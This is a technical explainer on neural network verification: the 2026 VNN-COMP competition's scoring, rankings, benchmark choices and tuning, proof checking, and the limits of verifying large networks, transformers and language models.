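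Zhou and colleagues note that each method so far works only with a particular verifier. Marabou did not enter the 2026 competition. NeuralSAT's developers are also working on the problem. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, as part of a growing body of research, and name mandatory proofs for "holds" answers as a long-term goal of the competition.

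### How proofs would change comparisons of speed

If proofs became mandatory, comparisons would need to define whether the time limit includes checking the proof. Suppose a verifier takes 60 seconds to solve an instance without a proof and 90 seconds with one, and the checker takes another 40. With a limit of 100 seconds, the instance counts as solved if the limit covers only the verifier, but not if it covers the total of 130 seconds. A comparison should therefore separately report solving time without proofs, solving time with proofs, checking time and proof size.

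Mandatory proofs could also change the ranking, because they would favour tight bounds over quick ones. In the earlier example of a hard instance, a verifier's fast setting needed 100,000 parts and its tight setting only 500. If every part adds about the same amount to the proof, the fast setting produces a proof 200 times as large. Mandatory proofs would also disadvantage tools whose speed depends on methods that no proof format supports yet.

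Until most tools can produce proofs, a comparison could show two curves for each verifier, one for all its "holds" answers and one for those with a checked proof. On the four benchmarks without known counterexamples, a program that printed "holds" for every instance would have a perfect first curve, but its second curve would stay at zero.

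## How does the annual competition compare verifiers, and what did it find in 2026?

Researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year since 2020. Its rules include time limits, tolerances and penalties. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 verifiers, up from seven verifiers in 2025, and the organizers presented the results in Lisbon in July.

### How the rules developed

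The organizers have gradually standardized how tools are tested. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, they introduced common file formats and hardware in 2021. Networks come in ONNX, a standard format for storing trained networks, and properties in VNN-LIB, a text format for specifying the conditions a counterexample would have to satisfy. In 2022, the organizers added a standard format for counterexamples and an automated evaluation. Each team supplies scripts that install its tool and run it on one instance, and the organizers run them all on rented Amazon cloud machines. They have also raised the penalty for a wrong answer since 2022.

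The competition has had two tracks since 2024. Participating teams vote on the proposed benchmarks. Benchmarks that at least half the teams vote for go into the regular track, which decides the main ranking. Those with fewer votes, but at least one, go into the extended track. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks and the extended track had six.

Until 2024, tools could earn extra points for speed. The organizers dropped this bonus in 2025 without explaining why in that year's report or the next. One possible benefit is that small differences in running time, which partly reflect the machine and the start-up correction, no longer affect the ranking. But large differences don't count either. In 2026, ten verifiers proved the first ACAS Xu instance, in times from 0.99 seconds for nnenum to 98.3 seconds for NNV, and each earned 10 points.

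The format for properties changed in 2026. Ladner and colleagues explain that the first version of VNN-LIB had no standard parser, so every team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different files. The format also could not express a linear relation between inputs and outputs, or a property that involves more than one network. Some benchmark designers worked around these limits by changing the network. In LinearizeNN, a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing controller, the network has extra connections that carry the inputs to the output layer, so that the property can refer to the inputs. The designers of a power-grid benchmark built the sines and cosines in their constraints into the network itself. These additions give a verifier more to analyze.

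VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear expressions and several networks in one property. All the regular benchmarks came in both the old and new versions, and four of the six extended ones came only in the new version. The organizers plan to use only the new version from 2027.

### From answers to a score

On each benchmark, a tool earns

10 × (number of correct answers) − 150 × (number of wrong answers)

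points. Timeouts and "unknown" count as zero. The organizers then scale the result:

score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the best tool's points on that benchmark).

A tool with a negative total gets a score of 0. The final result is the sum over all regular benchmarks, so the maximum in 2026 was 2,400.

For example, nnenum solved 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances and gave one answer that counted as wrong, so it earned 1,830 − 150 = 1,680 points. The best tools solved all 186 and earned 1,860 points, so nnenum's score was 100 × 1,680/1,860 = 90.3. Without the penalty, its score would have been 98.4.

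The purpose of the scaling is to give every benchmark the same weight, however many instances it has. Without it, safeNLP alone would supply 32% of the available points, because it has 1,080 of the 3,373 regular instances. With it, a set of 12 instances called cersyve, whose networks certify the safety of control systems, counts as much as safeNLP. A single answer then has a very different value on different benchmarks:

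| | cersyve | ACAS Xu | safeNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 12 | 186 | 1,080 |
| Best tool's points | 120 | 1,860 | 10,800 |
| Gain in score from one correct answer | 8.3 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Loss in score from one wrong answer | The whole score | 8.1 | 1.4 |

PyRAT lost 8.3 points for the one instance it missed on cersyve and 3.1 points for the 33 it missed on safeNLP. The penalty for a wrong answer is also much harsher on small benchmarks. On cersyve, a tool with 11 correct answers and one wrong one would have −40 points and a score of 0. The minimum score of 0 limits the effect of penalties on large benchmarks. Agate's 661 penalties on safeNLP left it with −97,530 points, but it scored 0, the same as it would have with −10 points.

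SV-COMP, the software verification competition, also gives its categories equal weight, but it divides a tool's score in each category by the number of tasks. VNN-COMP divides a tool's points on each benchmark by the best tool's points, so the best tool gets 100 even if it left many instances unsolved. For example, α,β-CROWN got 100 on the Challenging Certified Training benchmark by solving 38 of 60 instances.

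Because scores are divided by the best result, one tool can also change every other tool's score, as in a performance profile, and an undetected error in that tool could do the same. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT had the best result, with 200 unchecked proofs. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 instead of 61.5, and Vibecheck would have scored 90.2 instead of 55.5.

### The ranking

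The table shows the results of the regular track, the type of machine each team chose, and the commercial or closed software its tool uses.

| Place | Verifier | Score | Instances solved | Machine | Commercial or closed software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | GPU | Gurobi, on some benchmarks |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | GPU | Gurobi |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | GPU | PyRAT itself |
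| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | GPU | Gurobi |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | GPU | MATLAB |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | GPU | MATLAB |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | GPU | Gurobi |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | GPU | None |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | CPU | None |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | GPU | Gurobi, optional |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | CPU | Gurobi, optional |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | CPU | None |
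| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | GPU | None |

(The summary table in the competition report lists no licence for Vibecheck or Bright, but both teams name Gurobi in their own descriptions.)

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and Vibecheck 92%. On 13 of the 24 benchmarks, both scored 100, so the other 11 decided which of them won. More than half of the 65-point difference comes from a single benchmark, which tests traffic sign classifiers whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and Vibecheck 22, and these 14 instances were worth 38.9 points. Only one other tool solved any instance of that benchmark.

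NeuralSAT lost third place to PyRAT because of penalties. It solved nearly as many instances as PyRAT, but its penalized answers reduced its scores on safeNLP and SoundnessBench to 0. If it had answered "unknown" instead, it would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP and 50.9 on SoundnessBench and finished ahead of PyRAT with about 1,866 points.

Equal weighting also favours tools that can run on many benchmarks. Bright solved more instances than NNV or CORA but finished behind both. It supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, so it entered 11 benchmarks, on which it averaged 91 points. NNV averaged about 61 points on 19 benchmarks. Someone verifying an ordinary ReLU network would therefore learn more from the tables for similar networks than from the overall ranking.

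The first three places were the same in the extended track, where α,β-CROWN scored 600.0, Vibecheck 574.0 and PyRAT 478.0. On the track's adaptive cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported violations of 17. At least one property must therefore have counted as both proved and violated, yet no tool received a penalty. The rule for near-miss counterexamples, described earlier, allows this.

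### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck first competed in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people make by telling an AI model what they want instead of writing the code themselves.

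It combines methods that other verifiers use, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and an adjustable relaxation similar to α,β-CROWN's. Its developers describe its GPU branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". The same team also entered nnenum, an established CPU-based tool, which solved less than half as many instances.

This is good evidence that an AI coding tool can help experts turn published methods into a competitive verifier quickly. It is weaker evidence about what a beginner could do, because Bak has worked on verification for years and is one of the competition's organizers. The task also suits an AI coding tool unusually well. Most of the benchmarks were public before the project began, so the developers could test every change on thousands of instances and compare the answers with those of open-source verifiers.

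A more serious concern is whether users can trust Vibecheck's proofs, since an AI model wrote this large program in two months. Vibecheck received no penalties on any benchmark, including the two sets designed to expose faulty verifiers. But the competition penalizes only the false proofs it detects, so Vibecheck may have produced others. The same doubt applies to verifiers that people wrote, as the pooling error in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT showed.

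### What a basic tool shows about the benchmarks

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs a standard adversarial attack and then the two CROWN methods mentioned earlier. It never splits the problem into parts, so it returns no answer if the bounds from those methods are too loose. Kaulen wanted to show how much a non-expert could achieve with modest computing power, and to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to reveal differences between modern verifiers.

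SuperSimple scored 96.7 on the CORA benchmark and 20.6 on CIFAR-100:

| Benchmark | Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA (180 instances) | α,β-CROWN | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CORA | SuperSimple | 21 | 126 | 33 |
| CIFAR-100 (200 instances) | α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CIFAR-100 | SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 167 |

On CORA, the best tools solved only five more instances than the baseline, SuperSimple, mainly because most of the solved instances have counterexamples that a standard attack can find. The benchmark is therefore not much use for ranking advanced verifiers under its short time limits. It is still not fully solved, since no tool answered more than 152 of its instances. SuperSimple's score of 96.7 is relative to the best tool, and it solved 82% of the set.

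On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved nothing, partly because the benchmark leaves out the images that plain CROWN could verify. The low score therefore doesn't show that basic bounds rarely succeed on ordinary CIFAR-100 images.

MalBeWare, a set of malware classifiers, is the clearest example of an easy benchmark. SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 instances and tied for second place, one instance ahead of Vibecheck.

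Over the whole regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the 1,182 found by α,β-CROWN. It produced 544 proofs, 27% as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Advanced methods therefore made much more difference to proofs than to counterexamples. The comparison slightly understates what simple methods can do, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and solved nothing on several benchmarks with large or unusual networks.

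A baseline like this could also help to compare results across years, which the competition's scores don't allow. α,β-CROWN earned 97.9% of the maximum score in 2025 and 97.7% in 2026, but these figures don't show whether verifiers improved, because each score is relative to the best tool of the same year. If every tool had solved twice as many instances, the scores would be unchanged. The organizers suggest adding scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. Running an unchanged version of an old tool on each new set of instances would also help to distinguish better tools from easier instances.

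### What stays unequal on machines of equal cost

Each team chooses one of three Amazon machines that cost the same to rent. The first has 64 virtual processor cores, 256 GB of memory and no GPU. The second has 32 cores, 128 GB and an A10G GPU, and the third has 8 cores, 61 GB and an older V100 GPU. No team chose the V100 machine in 2025 or 2026.

Equal cost is a reasonable standard for a user who wants to know which tool achieves most for the same money. It doesn't separate a good algorithm from one that happens to suit GPUs, and if Amazon changed its prices, the same machines might no longer cost the same. Choosing a GPU machine can also mean giving up processor cores. NNV's developers gave up half of the cores they could have had, even though NNV uses the GPU only for its probabilistic method.

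The organizers concluded in both years that the best tools propagate linear bounds on a GPU and combine this with branch and bound. The top eight tools in 2026 all ran on GPU machines, which fits this conclusion. But the ranking is weak evidence of what a well-designed CPU verifier could achieve. Of the three tools on CPU machines, one is a deliberately basic baseline and another, SobolBox, relies on sampling. The third, nnenum, solved every instance of two benchmarks with small inputs or moderate-sized networks, but only 22 of 180 on CORA. PyRAT moved from the CPU machine in 2025 to the GPU machine in 2026 and came third both times, averaging about 76 points per benchmark each year. The benchmarks and the other entrants also changed, so this doesn't show that the GPU made no difference.

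The equal cost doesn't include software licences. The rules only require each team's installation script to obtain the licences its tool needs. Six of the first seven tools use Gurobi or MATLAB, and the other, PyRAT, is itself closed-source (its licence is free for academic research). A company that wanted to use one of them might have to pay a licence fee as well as the cost of the machine.

The results do not show that free software caused the other tools to place lower. Six tools need no commercial software. Two of them, ACT and nnenum, can optionally use Gurobi, but both took part in only about half of the benchmarks and lost points to penalties. The other four are a first-time entrant (n2v), a baseline, a sampling tool and an early prototype. The closest to a direct comparison is between NNV, which needs MATLAB, and its Python successor n2v, which uses free software. NNV scored 165 points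 more, but n2v found more counterexamples (1,045 against 963), and the two tools differ in much more than their licences.

### Tuning for each benchmark

Teams choose the settings of their own tools and have time to adapt them. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for final tool scripts. Teams actually submitted in mid-July, so they had about two months to try settings on the new benchmarks.

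In 2025, participants had to fix their settings before the organizers released the final test sets, which partly guards against fitting a tool to particular instances. The rule helps when the designer can draw new instances, as in the Collins benchmark on aircraft maintenance, where a script uses a random seed to pick points from a dataset. It doesn't help on ACAS Xu, which has the same 186 instances every year.

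The α,β-CROWN team, which won the competition, keeps a separate version of its code for reproducing its competition results and asks people to use the main version for everything else. A user who runs the main version with default settings may therefore get different results from those in the ranking.

Automated algorithm configuration replaces manual tuning with a program that runs a tool with many combinations of settings on a set of training instances, keeps the combinations that work best, and tests them on other instances. König, van Rijn and Hoos applied this approach to the mixed-integer solver inside two verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus. They built a portfolio, a set of good configurations that complement one another, and reduced the average processor time by factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus. König's thesis also has a chapter on configuring this kind of verifier.

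A tenfold reduction, with no change to a tool's basic method, can reverse many comparisons between tools. The figures are the largest average gains for older verifiers that rely on mixed-integer programming, so we can't use them to predict the gain for a GPU-based tool with very different settings. Kaulen and Hoos then studied the current leader in *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN* (2026). Kaulen cites this paper in his description of SuperSimple when he mentions how complex the leading verifiers are to configure.

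The competition can't measure the effect of tuning, because the organizers run each tool in only one configuration. They could measure it by also running each tool with its default settings and reporting both scores. They could instead give every team the same amount of automated configuration on separate training instances. The organizers hope to reduce tuning but have not yet proposed a rule to do so.

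### Who proposes and chooses the benchmarks

Researchers from competing teams proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team and three from the group behind nnenum and Vibecheck. These teams may propose problems that suit their own tools.

In the 2026 scores, α,β-CROWN had no obvious advantage on the benchmarks its own team proposed. It scored 100 on each of the 17 benchmarks proposed by others and lost points only on three of its team's seven. On those seven, it earned 643.9 points in total, slightly fewer than Vibecheck's 646.1. The choice of benchmarks could still favor some tools in a subtler way, because developers tend to propose the kinds of networks and properties they already work on, and a tool that supports these from the start has an advantage over one that doesn't. This bias can't be detected from the scores, since nobody knows which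 benchmarks other proposers would have added.

Participants also influence the result by voting. Seven of the benchmarks in the regular track, including the traffic sign classifiers, seem to have been in the extended track in 2025. An overview table in the 2026 report still places them there. α,β-CROWN scored 61.9 points more than Vibecheck on those seven. If they had stayed in the extended track, α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck in the regular track would have been 3.5 points instead of 65.4.

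A related competition, for control systems that contain neural networks, has the same difficulty. In a report on its 2026 edition, Sasaki acknowledges that agreeing on benchmarks required compromises and that the choice may benefit some tools more than others.

The organizers of VNN-COMP also have close ties to the entrants. The 2026 report has nine authors, six of whom belong to teams that entered a tool. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, helped pay for the computing in 2025 and 2026, and CEA-List, whose researchers develop PyRAT, did so in 2025. Organizers with enough expertise and no such ties would be hard to find in a small research field.

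The organizers publish the benchmarks, every tool's result files and the scoring scripts, so anyone can recompute the ranking with different weights or without a disputed benchmark. In 2026 they also released the evaluation platform, which lets outside researchers repeat the runs if they have suitable hardware and the licences the tools need. They released it mainly because running so many tools on Amazon's machines was becoming more expensive and because they wanted to let teams test entries on their own servers before submitting them.

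## How large are the networks that can be verified today?

There is no single size limit for verification. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters (weights and constants), and α,β-CROWN proved every property in that network's benchmark. The same verifier proved only 61.5% of the properties for vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters.

The table uses Ladner and colleagues' figures for six benchmarks. The time limits for VGGNet-16 and YOLO are averages over each benchmark.

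| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | What may change | Limit (seconds) | Best solved rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Distance, angles and speeds, within ranges | 116 | 100% (three tools) |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Every pixel, slightly | 100 | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Every pixel, slightly | 100 | 89.0% |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to all of them | 1,200 | 100% |
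| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 | 100 | 61.5% (100% if ACT is right) |
| YOLO | Unclear | 8,112 | The whole image, within a bound | 300 | 91.7% |

The competition's overview lists a range of 22,000 to 37 million parameters for YOLO, although the benchmark has only one network. The range is probably a copying error, because YOLO's row closely resembles the one for the database and streaming networks. For TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the overview lists 9,408 inputs, but the benchmark's description gives 64 × 64 colour images, which have 12,288 values. Cropping the images to 56 × 56 pixels would explain the smaller number.

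The solved rates also aren't directly comparable across benchmarks. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks leave out the easiest images, and the VGGNet-16, YOLO and transformer benchmarks have no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

Most of the parameters in VGGNet-16, an image classifier, have little to do with how hard the network is to verify. Its first convolutional layer applies 64 small filters at every position of a 224 × 224 image, so it has only 1,792 parameters but 3.2 million ReLUs. The first fully connected layer has 103 million parameters, about three quarters of the network's total, but only 4,096 ReLUs, or 0.03% of the roughly 13.6 million. As explained earlier, the search depends on how many ReLUs are unstable, which can't be determined from the total number of parameters or ReLUs.

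The number of inputs can matter more than either. TLLVerifyBench, a set of artificial networks with a special lattice structure, includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Several verifiers solved all 32 instances. With two inputs, a verifier can split the input region into a 1,000 × 1,000 grid and have only a million parts to check. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR image, halving each input's range once would give 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, parts. Zeros in the weight matrices also inflate the parameter count, because the designer combined separate computation paths into one fully connected network.

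The image-generating networks in the cGAN benchmark have up to 68 million parameters and five inputs. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 instances.

Input dimension alone isn't a reliable guide to how hard a network is to verify. TinyImageNet has three times as many inputs as CIFAR-100, with about the same number of parameters, the same time limit and a similar filter to remove easy images, but its best solved rate is nine percentage points higher. The largest inputs in the competition, about 1.2 million values, belong to an aerospace benchmark in the extended track. Four tools solved all six of its instances, but every solution was a counterexample, so the results don't show whether the tools can prove properties at that size.

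### How much of the input may change

The properties of VGGNet-16 range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, which are very different problems. A filter in the first layer covers 3 × 3 pixels, so one changed pixel can affect at most nine positions, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million ReLUs. In the second layer it can affect 25 positions. Every other ReLU in these two layers has a fixed, known value and is therefore stable, although the affected area grows in later layers. If every pixel can change, any ReLU in the first layer may be unstable.

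α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, so its solved rate is 100% at every region size in the set. Vibecheck missed two properties, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT missed three each. The published totals don't show whether these were the ones with the most changed pixels.

The result is impressive for the size of the network, but it covers only 18 properties, and the benchmark's description doesn't say how much the pixels may change. Even when every pixel may change, the changes can be tiny. In the MetaRoom benchmark, for instance, the best tools solved 99 of the 100 instances, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the images come from a simulated indoor camera that moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A robot would need a much stronger guarantee, since its camera moves much further than that between two images.

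Enlarging the region can make an instance easier. If a property fails in a small region, it also fails in every larger region around the same image, and the counterexample often becomes easier to find. The traffic sign benchmark uses nested regions of this kind, with five radii from 1 to 15 around each of nine images, three for each of three networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved the property for any of them. Because the regions are nested, the nine unsolved instances are probably mostly at the smallest radii, but the summary table doesn't separate the results by radius.

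### Why the verified transformers are so small

One of the two vision transformers in the competition has two layers, and the other has three. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. ViT-Base, the smallest of the original vision transformers, has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters. The competition's two transformers classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly.

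The main difficulty is attention, the step in which a transformer compares parts of its input with one another and combines them according to the result. A convolution multiplies inputs by fixed weights, while attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1. The tightest convex relaxation of their product is

|x + y| − 1 ≤ xy ≤ 1 − |x − y|.

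At x = y = 0 the true product is 0, but the relaxation allows anything from −1 to 1.

Splitting also helps less than it does with ReLUs. Fixing a ReLU as on or off removes its error, but splitting the range of x at zero only reduces the largest gap between the two bounds on xy from 2 to 1. Each further split of x or y halves the gap again, but it never reaches zero. The verifier can still prove a property once the remaining error is smaller than the property's margin, but it has no finite set of on/off cases that guarantees the search will finish.

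Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose two kinds of linear bounds for the products in attention, with parameters that can be adjusted to make the bounds tighter.

The number of products also grows quickly with the length of the input. A 32 × 32 image contains four patches of 16 × 16 pixels or 16 patches of 8 × 8. Each attention head in each layer makes its own set of comparisons between every patch and every patch, which takes 16 comparisons with the larger patches and 256 with the smaller ones. Attention then passes the results through softmax, which uses exponentials and a division and needs its own relaxation.

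The α,β-CROWN team also simplified its transformers by replacing the standard layer normalization with batch normalization. Layer normalization divides by a quantity computed from the current input. Batch normalization is linear once training is over, because it then uses fixed numbers. A result on these networks therefore doesn't carry over directly to a standard transformer of the same size.

ACT reportedly proved all 200 transformer properties, but until someone checks its proofs, 61.5% is the safer figure.

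### Sixty thousand tasks on networks trained for verification

The most informative data on scaling come from the 60,000 runs of α,β-CROWN that Kaulen used to select the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. There were 10,000 runs for each of six image classifiers. Three of the classifiers have a standard seven-layer convolutional design (CNN-7), and the other three are wider versions of it. Kaulen trained the classifiers with MTL-IBP, a method that includes interval bounds in the training objective. The runs include the easy images, which the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks in the table above leave out.

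| Dataset and radius | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timeouts | Robust share could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) | 34.60–35.92% |
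| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) | 28.35–32.36% |

(The last column adds the timeouts to the proved share.)

α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the 60,000 tasks. The other 2,994 timed out, and at 1,000 seconds each they took about 35 days of machine time.

Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and raised them by 70% on TinyImageNet, but it made no difference at radius 8/255. The larger radius also produced far fewer timeouts than the smaller one, even though each pixel can vary four times as much. Each network was trained for its own radius, so the difference can't be due to region size alone. A likely reason is that training for 8/255 pushes a network much harder towards weights that are easy to bound, which also lowers its accuracy from about 84%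 to 57%. The verifier would then have fewer unstable neurons to handle, and a wider network would add few new ones. With only one network of each kind, chance differences between training runs could also account for some of the pattern.

The timeouts also make it hard for people who train these networks to tell whether widening one has helped. At radius 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved fewer images robust on the wide network than on the standard one. But the wide network may be more robust, since it could be robust on as many as 74.61% of the images. The verifier would have to settle many of the remaining 2,091 tasks before anyone could tell which network is more robust.

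In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 selected instances, or 63.3%. Most of the difference from 95% comes from how many hard instances Kaulen chose to include. The selection described earlier consisted of 24 instances that α,β-CROWN had solved within 100 seconds, 18 that it had solved more slowly and 18 on which it had timed out. The competition's time limit averaged 360 seconds. If the tool had behaved as before under a uniform limit of that length, it would have solved at least 24 instances (40%) and at most 42 (70%), regardless of the quality of the networks. Different settings and hardware could move the result outside this range.

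The instances are still useful for comparing tools on difficult proofs. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and the basic tool SuperSimple each found 11 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN produced 27 proofs, Vibecheck produced 22 and SuperSimple produced none.

### What verifiers give up to handle larger networks

For larger networks, a verifier can skip the search and compute bounds only once. This method is sound but incomplete, because loose bounds can leave a property undecided. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes it as the usual way to scale to large networks, and applies the verifier CORA to language models.

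CORA represents a region as a zonotope, the set of all points

c + Gβ, where every entry of β lies between −1 and 1.

Here c is the centre and the columns of the matrix G are the directions in which a point can move. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns c into Wc + b and G into WG, with no error. At a nonlinear layer, CORA uses a linear approximation and adds an interval large enough to cover the approximation error.

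The shared entries of β preserve relationships that interval arithmetic loses. In the earlier example with two inputs between 0 and 1, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5β₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5β₂. Their sum is p = 1 + 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂ and their difference is q = 0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂. Adding p and q gives 1 + β₁, which has the exact range [0, 2], whereas interval arithmetic gave [−1, 3].

Even a single pass can run out of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations of bound propagation keep all weights and relaxation coefficients on one accelerator. The coefficients often take up more memory than the weights. VGGNet-16's weights take up about 0.55 gigabytes in 32-bit format, and the GPU that most entrants used in 2026 has 24 gigabytes. But writing 3.2 million neurons as linear expressions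 in 150,528 inputs would require about 480 billion coefficients, or 1.9 terabytes. In the early layers of a convolutional network most of these coefficients are zero, so a good implementation stores far fewer, but a fully connected network offers no such saving.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two techniques used to train large models. Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among several accelerators, which compute their parts at the same time. With fully sharded data parallelism, each accelerator stores a share of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them. Neither technique has to weaken the guarantee, but they reduce the memory each accelerator needs, not the number of cases to check. In the worst case, doubling the number of accelerators lets the verifier handle only one more unstable neuron in the same time.

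Compositional verification splits a network into parts and verifies each one separately. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool that does this. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the verifier first proves that the early layers map every input in the region into some set A, then proves that the later layers meet the requirement for every point in A. Together the two proofs cover the whole network, but each involves fewer layers than a single proof of the whole network would.

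Choosing A is difficult. If the first part computes p and q from the example above and A is the box with p in [0, 2] and q in [−1, 1], the second proof must allow for p = 2 and q = 1 together, which no input produces. The bound on p + q is then [−1, 3] again. Describing A in more detail avoids this error but makes A harder to compute and use. If the second proof fails, the property may still be true, because the failure may come from a point in A that the network never reaches.

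A third option is to accept a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability. NNV's version uses conformal prediction, which relies on sampling. In its basic form, the tool runs the network on m random inputs from the region and gives each one a score, such as how far the output moves towards a violation. It then sorts the scores. A further random input has a score no higher than the k-th smallest with probability at least

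k/(m + 1).

With 999 samples, for example, a new input's score has at least a 99% probability of being no higher than the 990th lowest sample score. The tool needs only 999 runs of the network, however many unstable neurons there are. The method can therefore handle larger networks and inputs, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

But the probability applies to inputs drawn at random in the same way as the samples, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose a region has ten inputs, each with a range of 0.4, and the counterexamples fill a cube with sides of 0.001. They make up about one part in 10²⁶ of the region, so random sampling would almost certainly miss them, but an adversarial attack might find them. In 2026 NNV received credit for 93 "holds" answers on CIFAR-100, more than PyRAT did, and the results table doesn't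 show how many of them, if any, came from the probabilistic method.

### Language models

In safeNLP, the competition's main benchmark on language, the network being verified is a small classifier with 128 hidden ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier takes a 30-number version of that list as input. Each input region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover only the classifier, so they wouldn't reveal an error in Sentence-BERT, and a new rewording could land outside the box.

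*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with two complete language models. BERT-tiny, which classifies sentences as positive or negative, has two layers and 4.4 million parameters. The version of GPT-2 it uses has 12 layers, 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words). For GPT-2, the property is that the highest-scoring next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input text change slightly. Tracking how all 50,257 scores depend on the input would take too much computation, so the method builds its zonotope for only some of them.

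At a radius of 0.002, it certified 54% of 50 samples with a safety factor of 1.5, and 40% with a factor of 2. The paper uses the larger factor because the smaller one let through some unsound certificates. With a factor of 2, tests found no unsound certificate in 150 combinations of sample and radius for GPT-2 or in 300 for BERT-tiny. This is encouraging, but a factor chosen by experiment doesn't give a proof in the sense used for ReLU networks. The regions are also very small and contain slightly altered numbers, not altered sentences. Replacing one word would probably move the input far outside them.

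*ZonoGPT* (2026), by Duong, Le and Nguyen, also targets this class of model. Ladner and colleagues cite it among the publications behind NeuralSAT. According to its subtitle, it is a step towards an abstract domain (a way to represent sets of values as they pass through the network) for large GPT models. None of the benchmarks described in the competition report contains a GPT-type model, so the competition does not independently test how fast the method is or how much it can prove.

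Deployed language models are much larger than GPT-2. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as the version of GPT-2 above, and some newer models with public weights have around a trillion. GPT-3's weights alone take up 350 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, nearly 15 times the memory of the competition's GPU, and a verifier also needs memory for its bounds. The inputs are longer too. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each attention head in every layer compares about half a million pairs of tokens, versus a few hundred pairs in the larger of the competition's vision transformers.

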